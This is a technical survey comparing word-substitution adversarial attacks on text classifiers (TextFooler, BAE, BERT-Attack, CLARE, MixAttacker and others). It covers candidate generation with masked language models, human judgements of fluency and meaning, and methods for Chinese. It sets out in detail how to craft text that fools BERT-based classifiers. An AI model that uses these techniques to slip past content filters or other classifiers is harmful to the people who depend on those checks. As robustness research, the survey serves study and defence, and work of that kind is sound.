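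These tests don't isolate the effect of the generator, because the two attacks also filter candidates differently. BAE's replace mode allows a closer comparison because it works much like TextFooler apart from the generator. Garg and Ramakrishnan ran both against BERT and two older kinds of neural network not built on BERT, an LSTM and a CNN. The table gives attacked accuracy, with TextFooler first and BAE's replace mode second.

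| Target | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 31% / 21% | 28% / 20% | 20% / 22% | 25% / 24% |
| CNN | 42% / 16% | 36% / 23% | 31% / 23% | 21% / 21% |
| BERT | 30% / 36% | 27% / 31% | 32% / 46% | 31% / 44% |

Across Garg and Ramakrishnan's seven datasets, BAE's replace mode beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests against the older networks but lost six of seven against BERT. They attribute the losses against BERT to the parameters that the generator and the classifier share because both started as BERT.

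The pattern fits this explanation. TextFooler did about as well against BERT as against the other two, so BERT is not simply harder to attack. But BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT against BERT, beat TextFooler in most tests. The evidence from CLARE is mixed. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced its compressed RoBERTa generator with BERT, its success rate on AG News barely changed, but it had to change 8.3% of the tokens instead of 6.1%. Shared parameters could explain the increase, or RoBERTa may be the better generator. Testing both generators against both kinds of classifier would help to separate these explanations.

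Masked language models can also suggest words to insert, which a list of synonyms cannot do, and insertion makes attacks stronger. When BAE replaced a word and then inserted another beside it, BERT's accuracy on the four review datasets fell to between 12% and 19%. On AG News, CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of texts with replacement alone, 68.1% with insertion alone and 79.1% with all three of its operations.

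### Fluency and grammar

TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". To measure how natural altered texts seem, Garg and Ramakrishnan showed three annotators 50 original texts from a dataset. The annotators then scored a shuffled mix of original and altered texts from 1 to 5, for grammar and for how likely each was to come from that dataset. On one dataset, the originals averaged 4.26, texts altered by BAE 3.91 and texts altered by TextFooler 3.17. On another, the averages were 4.35, 3.89 and 3.41.

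Li, Zhang and colleagues used automatic measures to compare the TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CLARE attacks on BERT classifiers. The figures below are in that order.

| Dataset | Success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 77.0% / 71.8% / 79.7% | 163 / 91 / 84 | 1.23 / 0.27 / 0.25 |
| AG News | 56.1% / 63.4% / 79.1% | 331 / 91 / 86 | 1.43 / 0.25 / 0.17 |
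| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 89.8% / 87.8% / 97.8% | 228 / 143 / 137 | 0.53 / 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 56.2% / 60.7% / 65.8% | 183 / 58 / 53 | 1.88 / 0.20 / −0.03 |

The original Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 51.5 and the news texts 62.8, so even CLARE makes text noticeably less predictable. The negative figure for DBpedia means CLARE's versions had slightly fewer detected errors than the originals.

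Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve TextFooler by adding a GPT-2 filter that kept only the 20% of candidates that best fitted the context. On Yelp, this lowered the perplexity to 90, about the same as BERT-Attack's, but cut the success rate from 77.0% to 34.0%, compared with 71.8% for BERT-Attack. A synonym list can therefore produce fairly fluent attacks, but it seems to run out of usable candidates much sooner than a masked language model does.

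Perplexity favors these generators because it is lower for predictable words, and masked language models are trained to predict words. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses most wrong verb forms. Human judges still agreed with the ranking. On 300 news texts that both CLARE and TextFooler had attacked successfully, judges rated CLARE's version more fluent and grammatical in 42.5% of responses and TextFooler's in 8.9%, and were neutral in the rest.

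*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger study, is less favourable to BERT-Attack. It surveyed 378 people about nine attacks. When participants saw an altered text beside its original, they said CLARE had added grammar errors in 16.4% of cases, BAE in 29.0%, TextFooler in 50.5% and BERT-Attack in 55.4%.

When participants saw the texts alone, the reported results almost reversed, with errors in 53.8% of CLARE's texts and 23.7% of BERT-Attack's. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that texts with grammar errors looked less suspicious than texts without them, which surprised them. A coding mistake may explain both results. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant it had no errors, but the analysis may have counted "yes" as reporting an error.

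### Why success rates differ between papers

BERT-Attack's own results on Yelp imply a success rate of (95.6 − 5.1) / 95.6, or about 95%. In the CLARE comparison, the same attack had a success rate of 71.8%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reran it using the TextAttack library's version and got 93.5%. The table compares the three tests, and the rates in its first results column follow from the attacked accuracies that Li, Ma and colleagues published.

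| | BERT-Attack paper | CLARE paper | Hauser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of Yelp texts | 157 words on average | At most 100 tokens | Under 80 words |
| BERT-Attack on Yelp | 94.7% | 71.8% | 93.5% |
| TextFooler on Yelp | 93.1% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| BERT-Attack on AG News | 88.7% | 63.4% | 79.4% |
| TextFooler on AG News | 86.7% | 56.1% | 85.0% |

Even the ranking of the two attacks varies between papers. BERT-Attack leads on both datasets in its own paper, but TextFooler leads on Yelp in the CLARE paper and on AG News in the test by Hauser and colleagues.

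Text length is probably not the main reason for the low figures in the CLARE paper. Short texts give an attacker fewer words to change, but Hauser and colleagues used even shorter reviews. Li, Zhang and colleagues made two other changes. They kept punctuation because they had noticed that removing it made the classifier easier to fool. They also gave every attack a similarity filter that compares only the 15 words around each change, which is stricter than BERT-Attack's usual comparison of whole texts.

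The effect of the filters is clearest in the test by Hauser and colleagues. The versions of BERT-Attack and BAE that they ran both take about 50 candidates from BERT. BERT-Attack required a sentence similarity of at least 0.2, while BAE required at least 0.936, which is stricter than the 0.8 in BAE's own paper. BERT-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of Yelp texts and 79.4% of AG News texts, compared with 31.5% and 14.3% for BAE.

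*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) also used TextAttack and found nearly the same result for BAE. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 81.6%, again a success rate of 14.3%. On short film reviews, BAE was much more effective, lowering accuracy from 84.2% to 36.5%.

Hauser and colleagues then required each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings, a rule that TextAttack's version of TextFooler already has. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp and from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News, and BAE's fell below 1% on both. Few of BERT's suggestions are close neighbours of the original word, and even fewer also pass BAE's strict sentence filter.

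Synonym attacks benefit from lenient rules too. TextFooler checks each new version of a text only against the previous one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Morris and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier comparison where TextFooler seemed to beat a genetic algorithm. TextFooler accepted words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic algorithm required at least 0.75. Under equal rules, the genetic algorithm's search succeeded more often.

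The filters also seem to affect which kinds of words an attack uses. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in the classifier's training data, and their replacements only 18 times. For BERT-Attack the medians were 585 and 344, so it mostly swapped common words for other common words. BAE's replacements had a median of four. Hauser and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack's loose filters let it pick the most damaging words, while stricter attacks have to rely on words that are rare in the training data.

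Many of those damaging replacements are typical of a different category. On AG News, 65.9% of the words that BERT-Attack replaced had their highest relative frequency in the correct category, compared with only 22.9% of the replacements. When such a replacement changes the classifier's prediction, the classifier may be wrong, or the text may now belong to the new category.

### Do readers still give the original label?

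Li, Ma and colleagues checked whether the original labels still applied by giving three annotators a mix of 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of two tasks and taking the majority label. On IMDB reviews, the annotators' accuracy fell from 0.91 on the originals to 0.85 on BERT-Attack's versions, a difference that could be due to chance with samples this small. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.70, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance.

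Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the larger drop to how MNLI was built. People wrote each hypothesis from its premise, so the two sentences share many words, and changing a shared word in only one of them can break the connection. This is plausible, but it means the attack changed the correct answer for a substantial share of the pairs. CLARE avoids part of the problem by not changing words that appear in both sentences.

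Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators correctly labelled the sentiment of 90% to 96% of original reviews, depending on the dataset. They correctly labelled 84% to 85% of reviews with words replaced by BAE, which uses masked predictions, and 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler, which uses synonyms. This suggests that masked predictions preserve sentiment slightly better than synonyms do.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found the opposite. They ran TextAttack's versions of the attacks against classifiers built with DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, and chose reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unrelated original texts, one at a time. For each text, participants labelled the sentiment and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other altered texts beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well they kept the meaning.

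| Attack | Candidates from | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | BERT, word masked | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, word masked | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Readers could hardly tell the original sentiment of the texts that BAE and CLARE had altered, as their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. Those two attacks also aroused the least suspicion of the four. Their texts seem to read fairly well but often express a different opinion. BERT-Attack kept the label more often even though its similarity filter is much looser than BAE's, which suggests that leaving the original word visible to the model helps.

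The software may have made BERT-Attack look worse than it is. The original program removes antonyms in sentiment tasks, but the rules Hauser and colleagues list for TextAttack's version include no such filter. If the filter was missing here too, some of the reversed opinions in BERT-Attack's texts may have come from antonyms that the original program would have removed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, with up to 40% of the words changed, so heavily altered texts were probably more common than in normal use. The share of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label, which makes this difference less important.

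Synonyms do not always keep the meaning either. PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet database, kept the label in 74.8% of cases in the same survey. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on pairs of questions, and human accuracy on the altered texts dropped to 71.5%. In one case, TextFooler changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

The best evidence from the attacks' designers that altered texts keep their labels comes from news. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked five people to label each of their 300 altered items from AG News. The answers matched the official label 68.0% of the time for CLARE and 70.1% for TextFooler. The match was only 71% for unaltered items, since categories such as business and technology overlap, so by this measure CLARE changed very few labels.

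### Does the rest of the meaning survive?

A text can keep its topic label even when its meaning changes a lot. In one of CLARE's examples, the dateline of a baseball report changes from "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT", so the text is still a sports report but gives the wrong city. Nouns make up 64% of the words CLARE replaces in AG News, so factual changes like this are an obvious risk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues asked their judges about meaning as well as labels. The judges rated CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses, and TextFooler's in 15.8%. But they had instructions to ignore differences in names and numbers, so moving a team to another city would not have counted against CLARE. They also only compared the two versions with each other, so the result doesn't show how close CLARE's versions were to the original.

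Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual replacements instead. For each of four attacks, they took 100 replacements with up to 11 words of context, highlighted the changed word, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning of the fragment. They also showed another 100 word pairs without context. Ten people rated each word pair on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 means "somewhat agree".

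| Attack | Average without context | Average with context | Rated above 5 with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Showing people the context helped the two attacks that use BERT and hurt the two that use synonyms, as one would expect if BERT's words suit the sentence and some synonyms have the wrong sense. The synonym attacks still stayed ahead, though PWWS, one of the two, lost the most. Chiang and Lee offer a reason for this loss. They checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts and found that only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" in a favourable film review is an example of this second kind.

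Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every replacement in an altered text would be acceptable:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single replacements that people accept. If q is 0.07, as for BERT-Attack, an attack that changes one word has a 7% chance of being valid, and one that changes two words has about a 0.5% chance. Using the actual numbers of changed words, the estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. These estimates are the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks do not preserve meaning.

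The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, the true share of valid attacks is higher than the estimate. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high, because several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. Even if the replacements in each text were either all good or all bad, only roughly 7% of BERT-Attack's texts and a quarter of TextFooler's would be valid.

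The standard is also demanding. An average rating of 5 requires most people to agree that a fragment means the same, while a topic classifier can still label a text correctly if only the topic is preserved. The ratings also depend on how the instructions are worded. In a trial run, many raters agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that fitting the context was not enough.

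Morris and colleagues had already found that synonym attacks preserve meaning poorly. The genetic algorithm averaged 2.70 on their five-point scale, even lower than TextFooler. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Singh and colleagues published examples in 2026 that show the same contrast between the two kinds of generator. In a review that called a film "powerful", BAE replaced the word with "short", while an attack based on counter-fitted embeddings replaced it with "emphatic". In another review, BAE replaced "mr" before a director's surname with "love", while the embeddings supplied "mister". But an attack using the embeddings also changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news report, a kind of factual error that BERT often makes. These are a handful of examples, and Singh and colleagues did not collect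 human ratings.

### Synonyms first, masked predictions second

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, conclude that an attack should turn to a masked language model only when it has no synonyms. Their targets are models that match images with captions. They argue that context alone cannot distinguish "love" from "hate" in a sentence such as "I love you", since both fit between "I" and "you". For each word x in a caption, the candidate set C(x) is therefore

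C(x) = { x′ : cos(v_x′, v_x) > 0.4 } if x has a counter-fitted vector v_x

C(x) = the top 10 candidates from BERT-Attack's method otherwise

The attack tries every candidate at every position but changes only one word. It keeps the caption that is least similar to the image, according to a model that the attacker controls, and then alters the image as well.

The example with "love" and "hate" applies most directly to attacks that mask the word, such as BAE and CLARE. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Captions are also short, and Li, Ma and colleagues suggested adding synonym replacement to BERT-Attack for short texts.

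Liu and colleagues give little direct evidence that their order of preference preserves meaning better. They report that the attack became less effective without the counter-fitted vectors, but this measures success rather than meaning, and they did not ask human readers to judge meaning. Their high overall success rates also depend on changes to the images. The earlier ratings by human readers give stronger support for putting synonyms first, since TextFooler kept both labels and meaning better than BERT-Attack or BAE.

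The fallback is still useful because fixed embeddings have gaps. TextFooler's embeddings, for example, have no entry for "cybersecurity". But a word without a vector also has no similarity score, so the attack cannot use the embeddings to reject a suggestion that fits the sentence but changes its meaning.

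## How can a model propose whole Chinese words instead of single characters?

The usual Chinese BERT has one token per character, which *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* describes as the typical design for Chinese models. It therefore needs two predictions to produce a two-character word such as 生活 ("life"). BERT-Attack and BAE propose whole words for most positions in an English text, but with this model they would propose single characters.

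An attacker can either build words from the predicted characters or switch to a generator with longer tokens. Building words takes a lot of extra computation, and with the usual method the replacement always has as many characters as the original word. Generators with longer tokens avoid both problems, but someone has to train them, and some attacks that use them still need a program to divide the text into words.

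### What a single character can replace

An example on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, shows the candidates that a Chinese model produces. The sentence is "Beijing is the capital of China", with a mask over the first character of 中国 ("China"). The model's five most likely fillings are:

| Filling | Resulting word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 中 | 中国 ("China") | 93.0% |
| 我 | 我国 ("our country") | 5.0% |
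| 祖 | 祖国 ("motherland") | 0.5% |
| 民 | 民国 ("the Republic") | 0.2% |
| 清 | 清国 ("the Qing state") | 0.2% |

All five fillings form a word with 国 ("country"), because the model uses the visible character when it predicts the missing one. "Our country" could replace "China" in some mainland news reports. But every candidate has to keep 国 and have two characters, so the model cannot produce 华夏, a literary name for China. The candidates also get worse quickly. The fifth is already the Qing state, which ended in 1912, and an attack that keeps 30 or 50 candidates would go much further down the list.

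Many words have no good replacement that differs by only one character. For example, 马上 ("at once") consists of the characters for "horse" and "on", and its close synonym 立刻 shares neither. Replacing 马 ("horse") with 驴 ("donkey"), which is close in meaning, gives 驴上, which is not a word.

### Whole-word masking

Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, applied whole-word masking to Chinese during training. A segmentation program first marks the words in the training text. Ordinary masking might hide only the second character of 北京 ("Beijing"), and the visible first character narrows the choice so much that the model hardly needs the rest of the sentence. Whole-word masking hides both characters whenever it selects either one, so the model has to rely on the surrounding words.

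Despite the name, a model trained this way still predicts one character at each position. The model in the Hugging Face example is one of these, and all its predictions are single characters. Li, Shao and colleagues, who built the first of the longer-token generators described below, conclude that such a model cannot directly supply the candidates an attack needs.

Whole-word masking helps when several characters are missing. *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* compares three Chinese models, trained with character masking, whole-word masking and both. It tests them on correcting grammatical errors by filling masks, using 10,448 sentences with 19,075 labelled tokens. Character masking worked best when the correction replaced or inserted one character, while whole-word masking was key to good results on longer corrections. An attacker should therefore prefer a model trained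 with character masking for swapping single characters and one trained with whole-word masking for filling two-character gaps.

### Filling two gaps at once

A character model can fill two neighbouring masks in one run, but it predicts each character separately and may mix up two words. In a constructed example, someone flies to a city with a two-character name, and the context makes 北京 (Beijing) and 广州 (Guangzhou) equally likely. The first character is then 北 or 广 with a probability of 1/2 each, and the second is 京 or 州 with a probability of 1/2 each. Multiplying the separate predictions gives:

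| Filling | Correct probability | Product of the separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 北京 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 广州 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 北州 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 广京 | 0 | 1/4 |

Neither 北州 nor 广京 names a city, but they score as high as the real names. More training would not solve this. For a missing word with characters c₁ and c₂, the training penalty is

−log p₁(c₁) − log p₂(c₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's predictions at the two positions. The average penalty is lowest when each prediction matches how often each character occurs at that position in such a context. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give all four fillings a quarter each.

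TextFlint, an open-source toolkit for testing language software, includes a program that fills two gaps to create test sentences for segmentation programs, not to fool classifiers. It looks for two-character verbs whose second character is a noun on its own, such as 看书 ("read books"), and replaces the noun with two mask symbols. It then runs Chinese BERT once and joins the most probable character at each position. In the documented example, "Xiao Ming likes reading books" becomes "Xiao Ming likes reading newspapers", with 报纸 ("newspaper") in place of 书 ("book").

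TextFlint discards the pair if both characters are the same or if LTP, a Chinese language-processing program, does not label the pair as a single noun. These checks should remove many meaningless pairs. But TextFlint tries only one pair at each position, so if the top two characters don't form a word, it leaves the text unchanged even when the model's next choices would have worked.

Filling the gaps one after the other avoids the mixing. If C is the context, the probability of a two-character word is

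P(c₁c₂ | C) = P(c₁ | C) × P(c₂ | C, c₁)

Once 北 is in place, the model should give 京 a probability close to 1 and 州 a probability close to 0. The score for 北京 is then about 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and for 北州 it is about 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Predicting the characters one at a time takes more computing, because the model needs a new input for every first character the attacker tries. With 12 candidates at each step, a two-character word takes 1 + 12 = 13 inputs and a three-character word takes 1 + 12 + 144 = 157. A poor first character also leads to poor predictions for the characters after it.

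The attacker still has to choose the number of masks in advance, and this sets the length of the replacement. With two masks, the model cannot propose the three-character city name 哈尔滨 (Harbin). The attacker can run the model again with three masks, but the probabilities from the two runs are not directly comparable, because each run assumes a different length and neither measures how likely that length is.

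### Combining and ranking characters

For words that span several tokens, BERT-Attack combines the candidates for each token and keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity. Li, Ma and colleagues designed this method for the minority of English words that BERT splits. In the Chinese reading material from Hong Kong described earlier, slightly more than half the words have two or more characters. With 12 candidates per character (K = 12), a 20-word sentence containing ten two-character words would have 10 × 144 = 1,440 pairs to rank before the attacker sends any to the target.

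The method also needs a segmentation program, such as Jieba, to find word boundaries. English BERT marks tokens that continue a word, which shows that "un", "deni" and "ably" belong together, but Chinese BERT's characters have no such marks.

BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible, which makes mixtures like 北州 less common. The original character usually has the highest probability at each position, so many of the best combinations will keep one of the original characters. For 今天 ("today"), an illustrative list might include 今日 ("today"), 今年 ("this year"), 今晚 ("tonight") and 明天 ("tomorrow"). All four are ordinary words and could get a low perplexity, but only 今日 means the same as 今天.

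Ranking by perplexity may not reliably remove non-words either, because BERT can see the characters it is scoring and tends to give visible tokens a high probability. A stricter test would hide one character at a time and ask how well the other predicts it:

score(c₁c₂) = log P(c₁ | C, c₂) + log P(c₂ | C, c₁)

This should give 北州 a very low score. It needs only 24 inputs for the 144 combinations of one word, because an input with 州 visible and the first character hidden scores all 12 first characters at once. But it can only replace a two-character word with another two-character string, however good the ranking is.

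### A vocabulary of pieces

Li, Shao and colleagues avoid combining single characters by training a generator whose tokens can have several characters. They built its vocabulary with SentencePiece, a method related to byte pair encoding that learns common strings from raw text and so needs no segmentation program. Because Chinese has no spaces to stop the merging, a token can be a character, a word or a short phrase.

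The vocabulary has 60,000 pieces. The counts below for each piece length are calculated from Li, Shao and colleagues' percentages, which add up to 98%.

| Characters | Share of vocabulary | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5,400 | 在 ("in") |
| 2 | 44% | 26,400 | 但是 ("but") |
| 3 | 24% | 14,400 | 自己的 ("one's own") |
| 4 | 17% | 10,200 | 这个问题 ("this problem") |
| 5 or more | 4% | 2,400 | 证券投资基金 ("securities investment funds") |

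The shares of two- and three-character pieces are close to those among the distinct subtitle words described earlier. But many pieces are not words. For example, 自己的 is a pronoun plus a particle, and 这个问题 is a phrase that a segmentation program would split.

A new vocabulary requires new training, because an existing character model has learned nothing about most of these pieces. Li, Shao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on text collected online. It has the standard BERT structure, with 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Its table of token vectors holds about 46 million numbers (60,000 × 768). The standard Chinese BERT has about 21,000 tokens, so its table is roughly a third of that size.

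The attack closely follows BERT-Attack but works on pieces instead of words. It keeps the top 12 candidates for each piece and doesn't need to combine them, because each candidate is a complete piece.

For 今天 ("today"), Li, Shao and colleagues list three candidates: the two-character synonym 今日, the shorter form 今, and 今天的 ("today's"), which adds a particle. Whether they fit depends on the sentence. In a constructed example, 今天会议取消了 ("today the meeting is cancelled"), replacing 今天 with 今天的 gives a grammatical sentence, "today's meeting is cancelled". In 他今天去北京 ("he is going to Beijing today"), the same replacement is ungrammatical because it puts the particle before a verb. The generator uses the words that follow, so it should rank 今天的 lower in the second sentence, but the attack may still use it if it is among the top 12.

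The extra lengths are not always necessary. In one example from Li, Shao and colleagues, the attack changes 打伤 ("beat and injured") to 重伤 ("seriously injured") in a court record of an assault, and the target model changes its label from intentional injury to drunk driving. Only one character differs, so a character-based generator could have made the same edit. The new word also contradicts the next sentence, in which a forensic examination finds the injury to be minor. A reader would still label the case as intentional injury, but might notice that something was wrong.

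Two of the generator's designers later worked on a general-purpose model with tokens of mixed lengths. Shao, Sun and Qiu (2024), in *探索中文预训练模型的混合粒度编码和IDF遮蔽*, also take the vocabulary from a large collection of text, which reduces the problem of rare and unknown words. They choose which tokens to mask by inverse document frequency, which is high for tokens found in few documents and low for tokens found nearly everywhere, such as the particle 的. Their model matched or beat earlier Chinese models on a range of language tasks. Meng and colleagues had found that whole-word models did worse than character models, partly because so many words were rare. Longer tokens therefore do not have to cause that loss if the vocabulary leaves out rare strings.

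### WoBERT and back-translation

WoBERT is a Chinese masked language model that predicts words. Its developers took a character-based model trained with whole-word masking, added common words to its vocabulary, and continued training it by masking and predicting words as single units. WoBERT's tokenizer segments text with Jieba and keeps the words that are in the vocabulary. It splits the others into characters, so the generator still works with single characters for an unusual name.

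An attack called MixAttacker uses WoBERT as its generator. Like BERT-Attack, it leaves the original word visible. It collects candidates in three modes:

- Replacement: WoBERT proposes other words for the position.
- Insertion: WoBERT proposes words to put before or after the original, and the attack treats the original and the inserted word as one new unit.
- Both: WoBERT proposes words to put before or after each replacement.

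The second and third modes let MixAttacker use phrases even though WoBERT predicts only one word at a time. In one hotel review, the attack changes the single character 冷 ("cold") to the four-character phrase 有些寒冷 ("somewhat chilly"), which combines a new adjective with an added adverb. The change weakens the complaint, and "somewhat" doesn't work in the original sentence, which says the room was so cold that the guest couldn't sleep.

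MixAttacker then tries to repair such sentences by back-translation, using the translation service Youdao to translate the altered text into English and back into Chinese. In another review, an insertion changes 不脏 ("not dirty") to 不脏太, which has 太 ("too") in the wrong place. Back-translation moves 太 and produces the normal phrase 不太脏 ("not very dirty").

Translation plays a large role in MixAttacker because of the order of the steps. MixAttacker first translates the whole original text into English and back, and if this alone changes the target's label, the attack ends without using WoBERT. Otherwise it goes through the words one by one and chooses among the candidates for each as TextFooler does. It then translates the chosen version into English and back. If the translated version changes the label, MixAttacker returns it, even when the untranslated version would also have worked. The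 attack fails once it has altered more than 20% of the text.

Translation can also remove information. In one news item, a court in Tainan will hear the case of an attack on Zhang Mingqing, a mainland Chinese official. WoBERT changes Tainan to Nanhu, and the target still labels the item as politics. Back-translation then removes the attack and the official's full name, leaving only a court that will hear the case of someone called Zhang. The label changes to society, and a reader might well agree with it. Translation changed this item more than WoBERT did, so the fluency and success rate of MixAttacker's finished texts are weak evidence of how well WoBERT works on its own.

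MixAttacker also gives some parts of speech priority when it ranks words. Its importance score is

I(w) = α × (T(w) + A)

where T(w) is the score that TextFooler uses, α is a weight for the part of speech and A is a constant that keeps the value in brackets above 1. For sentiment tasks, α can be 100 for adjectives and 1 for everything else. MixAttacker's designers found that T(w) ranged from about −3 to 10. With A = 4, for example, adjectives would score between 100 and 1,400 and other words between 1 and 14. The attack would then try every adjective before any other word, however little the adjective mattered to the target.

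### XLM-RoBERTa

XLM-RoBERTa is a 2019 masked language model that covers about 100 languages. Its single SentencePiece vocabulary has about 250,000 pieces, including some Chinese words of two or more characters. Liu, Cai and Qi chose it as their generator in *Expanding Scope* (2023) because popular Chinese models such as MacBERT, a variant of BERT, predict only single characters. It is also the default generator in the Chinese module of TextAttack, the library that Hauser, Singh and others used for their English tests.

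The attacker does not have to train a model. Jieba divides the text into words, the attack replaces one word with a single mask symbol, however many characters the word has, and XLM-RoBERTa proposes single tokens to fill the gap. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer might have divided the original word differently from Jieba, but this doesn't matter because the word is hidden. An attack that leaves the word visible has to find it among the generator's tokens or combine the predictions for its parts.

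Four replacements in the examples that Liu, Cai and Qi publish show how the length can change:

| Original | Replacement | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 没问题 ("no problem") | 没啥 ("nothing much") | 3 → 2 |
| 公开赛 ("open tournament") | 展 ("show") | 3 → 1 |
| 场景 ("scene") | 画 ("painting") | 2 → 1 |
| 没有 ("there is no") | 使用 ("use") | 2 → 2 |

Only the first of these roughly keeps the meaning, and in the same review the attack also replaced 好像 ("seems") with the particle 的, which makes the sentence awkward. The second turns the Volvo China Open into the Volvo China Show, and the target changes its label from sport to entertainment, as a reader might. The fourth removes a hotel review's complaint about having no Wi-Fi. Masking the original word makes such mistakes more likely, because "there is no" and "use" both fit before "Wi-Fi". A generator that produces whole words can still propose a word that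 fits the context but changes the meaning, as BERT does when it proposes "bad" for "good".

XLM-RoBERTa's pieces have to cover many languages, so its Chinese vocabulary is probably less complete than one built only for Chinese. A common Chinese word that has no piece of its own can never be a candidate, even if it would be the best replacement. The model may also fill a gap with punctuation or text in another script.

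Liu, Cai and Qi use three rules to limit how much the attack changes the text. The attack may not alter function words such as "but" and "I", may not change the same word twice, and must keep the altered text's similarity to the original at 0.9 or higher, as measured by a multilingual version of the Universal Sentence Encoder. TextAttack's Chinese example checks similarity over a 15-word window and skips the check for shorter texts, so many news headlines would go unchecked. This may be why the similarity check made almost no difference to success rates in the paper's news test.

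Some natural paraphrases replace more than one word at a time. *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* (Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a positive review in which the two words 价格便宜 ("the price is cheap") become 价廉 ("low-priced"), and a classifier changes its label to negative. An attack that masks one Jieba word at a time cannot make this replacement in one step. The piece-level generator could, but only if both strings are in its vocabulary. CLARE's merge operation, which covers two neighbouring tokens with one mask, could also do it with XLM-RoBERTa.

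The designs differ in what they require and what they can produce:

| | Combined characters | Piece-level generator | WoBERT in MixAttacker | XLM-RoBERTa in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Existing character model | From scratch on pieces | Character model trained further on words | Existing multilingual model |
| Segmentation program | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original word visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
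| Possible replacement | Same number of characters | Any one piece | One word, or two joined | Any one Chinese piece |

### Matching the generator to the target

The generator and the target can use different tokens because the attack passes ordinary text between them. When the piece-level generator replaces 今天 with 今天的, the target receives the new sentence and splits it into characters, so 今天的 is one token for the generator and three for the target. TextAttack's example likewise loads a tokenizer for the target that is separate from XLM-RoBERTa's.

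The attacker does have to choose a unit for measuring importance. Li, Shao and colleagues hide one piece at a time, and their formula puts a single mask symbol in its place whatever its length. Liu, Cai and Qi replace each Jieba word with a symbol for an unknown token. Their importance score is

score(w) = 1 − o_y(S with w replaced)

where o_y is again the target's probability for the correct label. The measure in BERT-Attack starts from the probability for the unaltered text instead of from 1. That probability is the same for every word in the text, so both formulas put the words in the same order.

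If the word boundaries are wrong, the attack may score and replace a string that is not a word in that sentence. In the earlier example 研究生命還有多少年, a segmentation program might wrongly select 研究生 ("graduate student"). Replacing those three characters would remove the 生 from 生命 ("life") and leave 命 behind. The piece-level generator doesn't use a segmentation program, but it can make the same kind of error because SentencePiece can also choose a common string that crosses a word boundary.

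Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *针对中文文本分类的多模态对抗样本生成方法*, use a masked language model to choose both the positions to attack and the replacements. They choose positions by combining the target's confidence with a measure of how widely the masked language model's predictions for each position vary. This could help an attack avoid words that influence the target's output but have no usable replacement. CLARE handles this problem by trying every position first.

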